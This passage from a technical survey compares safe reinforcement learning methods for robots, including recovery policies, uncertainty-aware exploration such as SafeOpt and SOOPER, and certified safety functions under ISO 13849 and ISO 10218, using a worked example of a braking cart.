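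In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) combine this switching rule with a learned backup policy. They criticize *Recovery RL* because its critic estimates the risk of the task and recovery policies acting together. Recovery RL may therefore block a harmless command because of what the task policy could do later. RECREG instead estimates the probability of a violation if the robot executes the proposed command once and follows the backup policy from then on. It allows the command if this probability is below a limit εₖ for the current step.

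The limits for all steps must add up to no more than the total acceptable risk ε. One suitable choice is

εₖ = 6ε / (π²(k + 1)²), with π ≈ 3.14,

which allows a robot to run indefinitely. For ε = 1%, the limit is 0.61% at the first step, 0.15% at the second and about 0.00006% at the hundredth. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the probability of ever violating the constraint is then at most ε, whatever the task policy does. The backup policy has to be safe enough in every starting state, and the risk estimates have to be correct.

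The conditions for the guarantee depend on how the algorithm obtains these estimates. If the transition probabilities are known, the guarantee holds from the first step of training. If the algorithm estimates them from data, the guarantee requires many visits to every combination of state and command. For dangers that become apparent within 50 steps and a permitted risk of 0.1% per step, the number of visits is around 2.5 billion times the number of states, leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor. A third version learns the risks directly, and its guarantee applies once learning has converged.

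In simulated environments with few states, RECREG nearly always reached the required safety probability. With known dynamics, it exceeded the requirement in three of four environments. In the fourth it reached 95.1% instead of the required 96%, a gap within the margin of error. A version with neural networks also reduced violations in the video game Seaquest, but there the guarantee depends on how accurate the learned model is.

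Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, address a different kind of recovery, in which the robot must eventually reach a goal region and stay there. They assume that an engineer already has a slow but reliable fallback controller that does this. Their wrapper uses the faster learned policy only in two cases:

- The learned policy's own value estimate exceeds the best value so far by at least a fixed amount ν.
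- A random draw permits it, with a probability that shrinks over time.

Both cases can occur only finitely often. If the estimate starts at −200, cannot exceed 0 and must improve by 0.1 each time, the first case can occur at most 2,000 times. If the probability in the second case starts at 1 and shrinks by 1% per step, that case allows at most 100 commands on average. After that, the fallback controller is permanently in charge, so the wrapped policy reaches the goal with at least the probability guaranteed for the fallback controller.

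The proof assumes that the fallback controller achieves this probability from every state, which rules out irrecoverable states. No controller could achieve it for a cart that may already be 3 m from the wall and moving at 4 m/s. The wrapper also does not check constraints, so the robot may violate some on its way to the goal.

### Recovery after something has gone wrong

Li and colleagues point out that the word "recovery" can be misleading, because most of these methods act before a failure. In other recent work on robot arms, the robot tries to undo a failure after it has happened.

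*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed script to help robots that get stuck during training, for example when a plug jams against its socket. If the arm is close to the object and has advanced less than 5 mm along a demonstrated path in 20 steps, the script moves it back to a safe point and replays the next part of the demonstration. The learned policies later succeeded without this help.

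*FAR* (2026) focuses on retries. A policy tends to repeat the mistake that made it fail, so the method adapts the policy's behavior after each failed attempt and adds some exploration. It improved success rates in three tasks on an xArm robot and reduced the need for people to reset the scene. *Recova* (2026) uses an AI agent to diagnose failures in a digital copy of the workspace and to develop separate recovery skills. After a recovery on the physical robot, the agent checks that the scene is back in order before the task resumes. If no recovery skill fits, a person demonstrates one.

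| Method | Platform and trials | Result | Basis for trusting the recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thananjeyan and colleagues | Surgical arm, 3 training runs per method | About 3 times the success-to-violation ratio of the next best method | Training only |
| Li and colleagues | Franka arm, 3 tasks, 50 training episodes each | 73.1% fewer failures | Training only, with reliability assumed in the theory |
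| Liu and colleagues | Franka and UR5 arms, 50 test episodes per task | No failures in any of the five insertion and hanging tasks | Fixed script, not proved |
| *Recova* | Four robot workstations | Mean success of 77.5% without recovery skills and 87.5% with them | Training or programming, with a check afterwards |
| Goodall and Belardinelli | Simulation, 10 random seeds per small environment | Required safety level nearly always met | Proof, if the risk estimates are correct |
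| Malaniya and colleagues | Four simulated environments | Highest possible observed rate of reaching the goal | Proof, if the fallback controller is reliable |

The methods with proofs have not been tested on physical robots, and the physical tests used arms in workspaces where most failures had minor consequences. A success rate of 87.5% is useful when the robot can try again, but would be unacceptable if every failure destroyed it.

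### A recovery policy that fails when it is needed

The most serious technical objection to learned recovery is that the recovery policy has to work in the states where it has the least experience. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that in most of their tasks, the recovery policy was already active when violations occurred, which means the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy could not prevent the violations.

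They consider this encouraging, because the robot could call a human supervisor at that moment. That would help an arm that can stop and wait, but not the cart, which may hit the wall because of a quarter-second delay.

Another answer is to give the recovery policy more experience of danger, as Li and colleagues do with demonstrated escapes. In simulation, however, between 879 and 3,393 training episodes per task still ended in failure during a million steps. Their theoretical analysis assumes that the recovery policy chooses a safe command with high probability, which is the point in dispute.

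A certified backup controller is a better answer to the objection, but only where engineers can build one. It also requires a model again, such as the figure for the cart's brakes.

### Damage that nobody can undo

Critics also object that some damage is permanent. A robot that has dropped a glass can drive back to its starting point, but the glass stays broken. If the state in Moldovan and Abbeel's definition describes only the robot, breaking the glass counts as recoverable, and so would injuring a person. Engineers can include the glass and the person in the state, but then they have to decide beforehand which changes matter. Dai's definition moves this decision into the reward, so the accident also counts as recoverable if the reward ignores the glass.

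Dai considers the opposite error, treating every mistake as final, common too. This is too cautious because people routinely replace worn parts and clear workspaces while a robot is learning. He adds a reset command that always returns the robot to its initial state, and judges a learning algorithm by how often it uses the command as well as by its reward. The finished policy must work without resets. He considers Moldovan and Abbeel's approach more appropriate for errors that cannot be repaired even during learning.

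For those errors, the robot must recognize the danger without experiencing it. Roderick and colleagues note that this is impossible without some prior knowledge, and suggest using analogies. A tightrope walker can practise a metre above the ground because the rope behaves the same way at any height. Their algorithm receives a bound on how much the dynamics can differ between two situations, and learns about the dangerous one by practising in the harmless one. It guarantees, with high probability, that the robot never takes a dangerous step during training. Someone still has to supply a correct analogy, and they tested the algorithm on two small simulated problems.

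## The case for accounting for what the robot does not know

Safety filters and certified backup controllers depend on figures such as the cart's braking rate. Researchers who focus on uncertainty argue that a controller should also track how reliable these figures are and leave larger margins where data is scarce. Unlike a fixed worst-case margin, these margins shrink as data comes in, so the robot can start cautiously and become faster.

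### Ignorance and randomness

Collecting more data can reduce a robot's epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data or knowledge, but not its aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from inherent randomness.

Suppose the cart moves at 3 m/s and an engineer describes its braking rate by a normal distribution with a mean of 2 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s². At the mean rate, the cart needs 2.25 m to stop. There is a 5% chance that the rate is below 2 − 1.645 × 0.2 = 1.67 m/s², at which the cart needs 2.69 m, so 2.69 m is enough with 95% probability.

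If the uncertainty is epistemic, the cart has one fixed braking rate that the engineer does not know exactly. Three test stops, each measuring the rate with a standard error of 0.2 m/s², halve the standard deviation to 0.1 m/s². If the mean is still 2 m/s², the 95% stopping distance falls to 2.45 m. But if the rate varies randomly from one stop to the next, perhaps because of dust on the floor, the distance stays at 2.69 m even after a thousand test stops.

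The 95% also means something different in each case. If the rate varies randomly, about one stop in twenty needs more than 2.69 m. If the rate is fixed but unknown, either every stop from 3 m/s needs more than that or none does, so the 95% describes only the engineer's belief.

### Worst cases and risk measures

An engineer who does not want to assign probabilities can use a set of possible values instead, as robust invariant sets do. If the braking rate is certain to be at least 1.5 m/s², 3.00 m is always enough. This bound needs separate evidence, such as a manufacturer's guarantee, because the normal distribution above gives a 0.6% chance of a lower rate.

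The 95% distance is a quantile, which risk analysts call the value at risk. It does not depend on how much farther the cart might roll in the remaining 5% of cases. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 95% is the average over those worst 5%. For example, on each of two floors, 95 of 100 equally likely stops might take at most 2.7 m. On one floor, the other five stops take 2.8 m each, so the CVaR is 2.8 m. On the other, four take 2.8 m and one, on a patch of oil, takes 5.3 m, so the CVaR is (4 × 2.8 + 5.3)/5 = 3.3 m, although the 95% quantile is the same.

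| Rule for the cart at 3 m/s | Distance | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Mean braking rate | 2.25 m | I at most, with a 50% chance that the distance is too short |
| 95% quantile | 2.69 m | II |
| 95% CVaR | 2.84 m | II, with allowance for severity |
| Worst case of 1.5 m/s² | 3.00 m | III, if the bound is correct |

The average of the worst 5% of outcomes is never below the 95% quantile, so a limit on CVaR always implies the corresponding chance constraint. Unlike the formulas for Levels II and III, a CVaR limit also accounts for severity.

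*Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a safety critic that predicts a normal distribution for the worst constraint value during the rest of the run. A chosen quantile of that distribution has to stay on the safe side of the limit. If the cart's smallest predicted gap to the wall has a mean of 50 cm and a standard deviation of 20 cm, the gap is at least 17 cm with 95% probability, and the command passes. With a standard deviation of 40 cm, the 95% bound is 16 cm past the face of the wall, so during training a shield policy that only minimizes violations takes over. In simulation, the method had far fewer violations during training than its competitors and earned similar rewards. Yu and colleagues left tests on physical robots to future work.

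### Gaussian processes and SafeOpt

A Gaussian process predicts an unknown function from noisy measurements. It gives a mean μ(a) and a standard deviation σ(a) for every input a. The standard deviation is small near earlier measurements and grows with distance from them. The interval from μ − βσ to μ + βσ should contain the true function, and a larger factor β makes the interval wider and more conservative.

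Sui, Gotovos and colleagues built the SafeOpt algorithm on such intervals in 2015. It searches for the best settings of a system while trying only settings that are safe with high probability. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, were the first to tune a controller with it. Starting from a controller that is safe but performs poorly, their version repeats these steps:

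1. Find the safe set, which contains all settings whose lower bound μ − βσ is above a safety threshold.
2. Within that set, find the settings that might be the best, because their upper bound exceeds the highest lower bound.
3. Also find the settings whose measurement might add new settings to the safe set.
4. Of all the settings found in steps 2 and 3, try the one with the widest interval on the robot, and update the Gaussian process.

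For the cart, the setting might be the distance from the wall at which it starts to brake, and the measured quantity might be the gap left when it stops. Suppose the Gaussian process predicts a gap of 30 cm for a new setting, with a standard deviation of 10 cm. With β = 2, the lower bound is 10 cm and the cart may try the setting. With β = 4, the lower bound is −10 cm, so the cart may not try the setting until measurements closer to it narrow the interval.

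Berkenkamp and colleagues used β = 2 and reported no failures on their quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. A longer study by the same three researchers, *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), tuned two settings of a controller that had to move the quadrotor by one metre. In 30 flights, the algorithm never tried a setting below the safety threshold.

The quadrotor did crash seriously when the researchers switched to a nonlinear controller. They had defined safety as good tracking of the target position, and the algorithm moved towards aggressive settings that tracked well but amplified sensor noise. The safety measure did not capture this danger, so the crash had nothing to do with how well the Gaussian process represented its uncertainty. After the researchers added a limit on angular velocity, the algorithm stayed within both limits. They later had the quadrotor fly in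 circles and raised its speed from 1 to 1.8 m/s, and the algorithm tried no unsafe settings.

### From settings to dynamics

SafeOpt treats a whole run as a single measurement and is practical only for a few settings. In 2017, Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues applied the same idea to the robot's dynamics, using a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the robot's resting point and positive elsewhere. If the function falls at every step for every dynamics model within the confidence interval, the robot stays in a bounded region and eventually settles. The algorithm finds the largest region where it can show this, collects data at the points in that region where the model is most uncertain, and repeats the calculation with the improved model. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, point out two practical drawbacks. Someone has to reset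 the system manually at each time step, and the algorithm has to divide the state space into a grid.

Gaussian processes also become slow with large data sets, because computation time grows with the cube of the number of data points. Researchers therefore often use an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained separately to predict the same thing. Where their predictions differ, the data probably does not determine the answer, so the standard deviation of the predictions serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

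### Exploring from a cautious policy

Wendl and colleagues start from a prior policy, a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on recorded data. While their algorithm, SOOPER, learns a better one, it switches to the prior policy whenever the new policy might exceed a budget d on expected discounted cost. Before each command u in state x, it calculates

Φ = cost so far + γᵏ Q(x, u),

where Q is the predicted cost of executing u and then following the prior policy. The prediction adds λσ to the cost of each step, where σ is the uncertainty of the dynamics model. If Φ reaches d, the prior policy takes over.

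Suppose the cart has a budget of 1 and has used 0.3 of it early in a run. The learned policy proposes a command to keep accelerating. The model predicts a further cost of 0.4 if the prior policy takes over afterwards, and uncertainty adds 0.5 to that prediction. The total of 1.2 is over budget, so the prior policy takes over at once. After more runs in similar states, uncertainty might add only 0.1, and the algorithm would allow the same command.

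The learned policy trains on runs generated by the model. A run ends where the prior policy would take over, and its final reward is a pessimistic estimate of the further reward the prior policy would collect from there. The learned policy therefore benefits from avoiding the switch only if it can do better than the prior policy. A bonus for visiting uncertain states makes the learned policy explore.

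Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode of learning. They also prove that the average shortfall in reward per episode approaches zero. The proofs assume that

- the noise is Gaussian, and the dynamics, reward and cost change at limited rates that the designer knows,
- the designer knows a bound on the complexity of the dynamics, and the model's confidence intervals contain the true dynamics, and
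- the prior policy meets the budget for every plausible model and, from every state, incurs no more expected cost than the best safe policy.

Here, 1 − δ is the probability that the model's intervals are right. The constraint itself is at Level I, so individual runs may still contain collisions.

The theorem also requires a very large λ. With seven state variables, γ = 0.99, β = 2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a cost of at most 1 per step, λ is about 7,200. A model uncertainty of just 0.001 at every step would then add 720 to the predicted cost, even though the discounted cost can never exceed 100. The prior policy would therefore remain in control. In the experiments, Wendl and colleagues treat λ as an adjustable setting. On a simulated cart-pole, higher values made constraint satisfaction more robust, and lower values earned more reward.

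In five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the prior policy was trained on, SOOPER kept the cost within its budget throughout learning. Wendl and colleagues compared it with SAILR, which also falls back on a backup policy, and with two methods for constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) that don't guarantee constraint satisfaction during learning. None of the three met the constraint and achieved clearly higher reward than SOOPER in the same task.

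The hardware test used a small remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands per second and had to reach a goal behind three tires. In five repetitions, the learned policy eventually earned about twice as much reward as the prior policy, and the measured cost stayed within the budget throughout. A second version, whose prior policy came from about ten minutes of recorded driving, also met the constraint. On the physical car, Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER only with its own prior policy, so we do not know whether a simpler method would have been just as safe.

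### Sampling plausible robots

A penalty for uncertainty can make the robot more cautious than necessary. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead draw M random dynamics models, f¹ to fᴹ, from a Gaussian process and require a policy to be safe in all of them:

C(π, fᵐ) ≤ d − Δ for m = 1, …, M,

where C is the expected total cost and Δ a safety margin. For the cart, this amounts to simulating the policy with many plausible braking rates and rejecting it if the cost is too high for any of them. After each episode, the algorithm clips the sampled models to the latest confidence intervals, so they move closer to the real robot.

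Exploration is also a constraint, which requires the expected uncertainty along the policy's path to exceed a threshold. The robot therefore explores deliberately only when it would learn too little from the most rewarding policy. Learning ends once no safe policy can meet the threshold.

The safety proof needs at least one sampled model to be within a distance ζ of the true dynamics. To ensure this with probability 1 − δ, the number of samples must be at least

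M = ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ(ζ)))).

Here n is the number of state variables, B bounds how complex the error of the initial model can be, and φ(ζ) grows as ζ shrinks. With δ = 5%, B = 2 and φ = 1, a cart with two state variables needs about 1,200 samples, and a car with seven needs about 4 billion. These figures are optimistic. In a 100-step run with a cost of at most 1 per step and a noise level of 0.1, keeping the cart's margin Δ below 1 requires ζ below about 0.000007, which would make φ far greater than 1.

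With enough samples and an initial model that allows at least one policy that is safe with some margin, every policy during learning meets the budget with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Vignola and colleagues also prove that learning ends after finitely many episodes. The final policy is nearly as good as any the algorithm can reach through a continuous series of safe policies.

They describe their bound on M as a conservative worst case and used 30 samples in their simulations with Gaussian processes. On two tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a cart-pole, the method met its constraint in every episode. A baseline that enforced the constraint only for the mean model violated it on both tasks. The simulations used a sampling procedure that the theory does not cover. When Vignola and colleagues compared three sampling procedures, one caused slight violations on the cart-pole.

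For the physical race car, Vignola and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks, which they first trained on 25,000 recorded steps from a safe but slow policy. They measured cost as the kinetic energy lost in collisions and set a budget that allowed light contact with the tires. In three repetitions of 75 episodes, the car improved its reward and stayed within this budget. The baseline that used only the mean estimate incurred higher costs. Vignola and colleagues state that the theorems do not carry over to the neural network version.

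### Handing over in unfamiliar states

Uncertainty can also help a robot decide when to use a recovery policy. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) trains a safety critic that outputs both the risk of a violation and a measure of how much evidence supports that estimate. A recovery policy, pretrained on human demonstrations, takes over if the risk is too high or the evidence too weak. The method runs two such critics and uses the higher of their two risk estimates and the higher of their two uncertainties. Each critic produces both numbers in a single pass, so a decision takes 2.6 milliseconds, compared with 8.2 for an ensemble.

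Shithil and Liu had a Franka arm learn to insert a USB connector without touching the rest of the motherboard or pressing too hard. Each method had three training sessions of three hours. When the recovery policy reacted to both estimated risk and uncertainty, there were 15 unsafe events per session on average, compared with 32 when it reacted only to estimated risk and 56 without any recovery policy. The final success rates were 83%, 66% and 71%, respectively. The difference between 15 and 32 is good evidence that accounting for uncertainty helps, because the critic, recovery policy and task were the same. Shithil and Liu give no formal guarantee.

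The table compares the theory behind these methods with what the researchers used on their robots.

| Method | Condition in the theory | Used on the robot | Result on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* | β calculated from a known complexity bound | β = 2 | No unsafe settings in 30 flights, but a crash when safety meant only good tracking |
| SOOPER, by Wendl and colleagues | Intervals that contain the true dynamics | Ensemble of neural networks | Cost within budget in 5 repetitions |
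| Sampled models, by Vignola and colleagues | Enough samples from a Gaussian process | 5 neural networks | Cost within budget in 3 repetitions |
| SEVI, by Shithil and Liu | No guarantee | Two critics that estimate their own evidence | 15 unsafe events per session |

### When the confidence is misplaced

A guarantee based on confidence intervals is only as good as their calibration, meaning how often they contain the truth. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues test this in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024). They found that all known implementations of SafeOpt replaced the calculated β with a convenient constant, usually 2, 3 or 4. A valid choice is

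β = B + (R/√λ) √(ln det(I + K/λ) − 2 ln δ),

where R limits the noise, λ is the noise variance assumed in the model (not the penalty above) and K contains the kernel's values for all pairs of tested settings. The kernel is the function that determines how similar the model expects the outputs at two inputs to be. B is an upper bound on the true function's norm, a measure of its complexity relative to the kernel. For a function with a norm of 10, β has to be at least 10, five times the usual constant.

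They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one artificial function with different choices of β:

| Choice of β | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|
| Constant, β = 2 | 2,862 |
| Calculated with a norm of 2.5, well below the true value | 1,338 |
| Calculated with the true norm | 0 |

The last two settings were supposed to limit unsafe runs to 1%. These results are for an artificial function, so they do not show that a quarter of robot experiments with β = 2 are unsafe, and the quadrotor tests went well with that value. But someone who needs safety from the first trial cannot find a good constant by trial and error.

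The correct formula still requires a value for B, the bound on the norm. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive the norm from what they know about a machine. Guessing a very high value can make the intervals so wide that the algorithm cannot explore at all. The proofs for SOOPER and for sampled models also assume a known bound of this kind, but on the dynamics instead of a performance measure.

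The kernel can also be wrong. Its length scale sets how far apart two inputs can be before a measurement at one is little help in predicting the value at the other. Suppose the floor has a slippery strip 20 cm wide, and the model of the cart's brakes has a length scale of 1 m. After good test stops on both sides of the strip, the model confidently predicts good braking on it. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* keeps the length scale fixed during tuning, because fitting it to data the algorithm selects can produce intervals that miss the true function. The tuning is then safe only if the engineer chose a suitable length scale.

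The networks in an ensemble can agree and still be wrong. If all five were trained only on stops on a dry floor and the cart has no moisture sensor, they will all predict normal braking on a wet floor. In Shithil and Liu's USB task, an ensemble detected 82% of unsafe runs under familiar conditions but only 43% after they added distracting objects and rearranged the cables. The detection rate of their own critic fell from 82% to 57%, so it still missed more than two in five unsafe runs in the unfamiliar conditions, where a measure of ignorance matters most.

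### Assumptions that engineers can check

One reply is to estimate the norm from data. *PACSBO* (2024) does this instead of requiring a known bound, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proves that its algorithm remains safe with an estimated norm.

Fiedler and colleagues would rather base safety on quantities that engineers already use. Their algorithm, LoSBO, needs a bound E on the measurement error and a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the measured quantity can change with the setting. After measuring a value y at setting a, it allows a new setting a′ if

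y − E − L|a − a′| ≥ h,

where h is the safety threshold. The Gaussian process still suggests which settings to try, but even a badly calibrated one cannot make the algorithm choose an unsafe setting.

For example, the cart starts braking from 3 m/s at 3.5 m from the wall and stops with a measured gap of 1.2 m, accurate to 10 cm, so the true gap is at least 1.1 m. On a uniform floor, braking one centimetre later reduces the gap by one centimetre, so L = 1. The cart may therefore brake up to 1.1 m later, at 2.4 m from the wall. It needs 2.25 m to stop, so it stops 15 cm from the wall.

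This guarantee also depends on an assumption, but one that is easier to interpret. If the floor becomes more slippery towards the wall, each centimetre of delay reduces the gap by more than a centimetre, and L = 1 is too low. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* objects that Lipschitz constants are about as hard to estimate as norms. Fiedler and colleagues agree that estimating L from trials is unsuitable here, because the trials would have to be safe. They suggest deriving it from physics or an accurate simulation, but that again requires a model.

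### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction corrects a model's intervals with fresh measurements and needs no assumption about kernels or norms. An engineer records n errors on data the model has not seen, sorts them from smallest to largest, and uses the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the margin. The next error exceeds this margin with probability at most α. For the cart, 19 test stops from 3 m/s are enough for a 95% bound, since 20 × 0.95 = 19. The twentieth stop has at most a 5% chance of taking longer than the longest of the first 19. A 99% bound requires at least 99 test stops.

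The calculation requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the old and new errors is equally likely. Twenty stops on the same floor with the same load may satisfy this. If the twentieth stop is on a wet floor, the errors are not exchangeable and the 5% bound no longer applies. The bound also covers only the next stop, so limiting the risk of a whole run requires calibrating on complete runs.

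Learning itself breaks exchangeability, because each new policy takes the robot to different states. Kushwaha and Biron's margins, for example, failed for newly trained policies. Vignola and colleagues note that conformal guarantees are typically post hoc. They suit a finished policy in stable conditions better than a robot that is still exploring. Like the drone near the fan, a robot can also compare its predicted and actual motion as it runs and slow down when the errors grow, but this works only if it detects the change while it can still stop.

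## The case for certified protection outside the learned controller

A robot that estimates its own uncertainty can still fail to detect a wet floor. Industrial safety engineers therefore surround the policy with a few simple protective functions, such as a laser scanner that triggers the brakes, and assess how reliably those functions work rather than trying to prove the policy safe. Hobbs and colleagues consider protection outside the controller a near-term route to certifying autonomous controllers, because traditional safety standards may not apply directly to the main controller. They add that this protection should increase confidence in the whole system, but that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

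Safety filters also work outside the policy, but the theorems about them assume that the sensors, computer and brakes function. Safety engineers start by assuming that any of these could break.

### Risk assessment and safety functions

The engineers' first step is to list the ways in which a machine could hurt someone. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, defines risk as a combination of the probability and the degree of an injury. It requires manufacturers to repeat these steps:

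1. Determine the limits of the machine, including its intended use and any misuse they can reasonably foresee.
2. Identify the hazards.
3. Estimate the risks from the severity and probability of injury.
4. Decide whether the risks need reducing.
5. Eliminate the hazards or reduce the risks.

In the last step, a safer design takes priority over protective devices, which take priority over warnings to users. Suppose the cart could crush someone against a warehouse wall. The manufacturer might first fit a weaker motor, then add a scanner that stops the cart when someone comes close, and finally explain the remaining risk in the manual. None of these measures requires knowledge of the policy.

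A safety function carries out a protective measure, and its failure could increase the risk. The automatic stop is a safety function, but the learned policy is not unless someone relies on it for protection.

### Performance levels and integrity levels

ISO 13849-1, a standard for machine controls, grades the reliability of safety functions by performance level (PL), from a to e. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, grades it by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. Both scales use the average frequency of dangerous failures, which Schneider Electric, a manufacturer of industrial controls, explains as the probability per hour that the safety system fails dangerously and cannot perform its function correctly.

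The table combines the performance level bands that Certifico lists with the integrity levels for functions in frequent or continuous use.

| Dangerous failures per hour | Performance level | Safety integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | a | None |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c | 1 |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d | 2 |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e | 3 |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | None | 4 |

The dangerous failure rates of all the parts in a safety function add up. If the cart's scanner fails dangerously 2 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, its safety controller 10⁻⁷ times and its brake 4 × 10⁻⁷ times, the total is 7 × 10⁻⁷, which is within the band for PL d. If the brake instead fails 9 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, the total rises to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ and the stop drops to PL c, although each part alone is within the band for PL d.

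Redundancy is often necessary. A single chain of sensor, logic and brake that fails dangerously once in 100 years on average has a dangerous failure rate of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, slightly too high for PL d. Engineers can reach a higher level by adding a second chain that can stop the cart on its own, or automatic tests that find faults before anyone needs the stop.

According to *Safety of machine controls to EN ISO 13849*, a page from DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, a few parameters are enough to determine the performance level. This works because the parts are simple and engineers know how they fail, but no comparable calculation exists for a large neural network.

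### Two meanings of "level"

Safety Levels I to III describe how strictly a robot satisfies its constraints, whereas performance and integrity levels describe how reliably a protective function works. A filter with a valid proof of invariance offers no protection while its computer is down, and a PL e stop, however reliable, will still let the cart hit people if it triggers too late.

The typical numbers also differ greatly in scale. A robot with a 1% chance of a violation in each 10-second run averages 3.6 runs with violations per hour of running. PL d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours, a rate at least 3.6 million times lower. This ratio does not mean that one robot is millions of times safer than another, because the two figures count different things. A violation may be harmless, such as a humanoid squatting slightly too low, while a dangerous failure means that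 the protective function no longer works.

Engineers can combine the two rates if the protective function prevents the same violations. Suppose the learned policy would drive the cart into someone 3.6 times per hour, and a PL d stop prevents this whenever it works. If the stop fails, an accident follows about 17 minutes later on average. If engineers repair the stop after each accident, the cart has less than one such accident per million hours. Making the policy ten times safer would hardly change this figure, because an accident would still follow soon after the stop failed. This is the engineers' best argument for investing in the stop first.

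The calculation assumes that a working stop always prevents the accident. The hourly failure rate excludes cases where the scanner works as designed but a stack of boxes hides the person, or where the floor is more slippery than the engineer assumed.

### Separation as a stopping distance

Speed-and-separation monitoring keeps a robot far enough from people that it can stop before touching them. The rule extends the cart's stopping calculation to an obstacle that walks towards the robot. Let v be the cart's speed, a its braking rate, τ the delay before the brakes engage and v_h the person's walking speed. The cart needs τ + v/a seconds to stop, and the person keeps walking for all of that time, so the required distance is

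S = v_h(τ + v/a) + vτ + v²/(2a) + C.

The first term is the distance the person covers. The next two are the distances the cart travels before and during braking, and C is an allowance for sensor error and for an arm that reaches forward before the scanner detects it. If the person stands still and there is no delay or allowance, only v²/(2a) remains, the same stopping distance as in front of the wall.

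The table assumes a braking deceleration of 2 m/s², a delay of 0.25 s, an allowance of 0.2 m and a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a common value in machine safety.

| Speed of the cart | Distance the person walks | Distance the cart travels | Required separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.6 m | 0.08 m | 0.9 m |
| 1 m/s | 1.2 m | 0.5 m | 1.9 m |
| 2 m/s | 2.0 m | 1.5 m | 3.7 m |
| 4 m/s | 3.6 m | 5.0 m | 8.8 m |

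A cart moving at 2 m/s therefore has to start braking when someone is 3.7 m away, or slow down earlier. This rule depends on the brakes but not on the policy. If the brakes can slow the cart at only 1.5 m/s², the required separation at 2 m/s is about 4.6 m. Safety engineers thus need the same figure as control theorists, and they measure it. The robot standard ISO 10218-1, from the International Organization for Standardization, or ISO (2025), includes a mandatory procedure for measuring stopping time and distance.

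### Limits on force

Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it gentle enough to avoid injury. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of ISO's robotics committee, distinguishes transient contact, in which the robot pushes a body part that can move away, from quasi-static contact, in which it clamps the body part, for example a hand against a table. Pressure limits matter most for sharp edges, and force limits for broad or padded surfaces.

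A simple spring model shows how a force limit becomes a speed limit in transient contact. If the robot and the body part have an effective combined mass m and the body part has stiffness k, the energy of motion mv²/2 turns into spring energy F²/(2k), so the peak force is

F = v√(mk).

With an illustrative force limit of 150 N, a mass of 4 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 N/m, the robot may move at up to 0.47 m/s. Quadrupling the mass halves the permitted speed. The robot also needs a limit on the force itself, because when it clamps someone, its motors can keep pushing after it has stopped, however slowly it was moving.

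Such limits are hard for large humanoids to meet. In *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues mention a lawsuit against the robotics company Figure AI in which a former safety engineer alleged that its humanoids could produce more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. The survey cites no measurements for this allegation.

### ISO 10218 and robots that balance

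In February 2025, ISO published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers its use in a particular workplace. The new editions incorporate ISO's earlier specification for robots that work near people. They also drop the term "collaborative robot" because only a whole application can be safe for collaboration, and an arm that moves gently on its own may be dangerous once it holds a knife.

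The previous edition generally required PL d with redundant hardware for safety functions. IBF Solutions reports that the new edition instead assigns a default level to each function:

| Safety function | Default level |
|---|---|
| Emergency stop | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop, triggered by a protective device | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed of at most 0.25 m/s | PL d or SIL 2 |

A designer can choose a different level after a more thorough risk assessment. Robots too weak to pose a significant hazard belong to a new Class I, for which PL b is usually enough. Since 7 September 2026, manufacturers who follow the standard are presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the EU's Machinery Directive, the predecessor of the Machinery Regulation.

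ISO 10218 applies only in workplaces that exclude the public, and it does not address the risks of robots that move around and balance. A proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, argued for a new standard because the standard for driverless trucks does not cover these robots either, although companies already use them. ISO is developing ISO 25785-1 for robots that need active control to stay upright, including legged robots and robots that balance on wheels. The text had reached the committee draft stage by mid-2026, so its requirements can still change. DIN, the German standards body, lists a project, begun in January 2026, to adopt it as a European standard. The draft leaves homes and other non-industrial environments to other standards.

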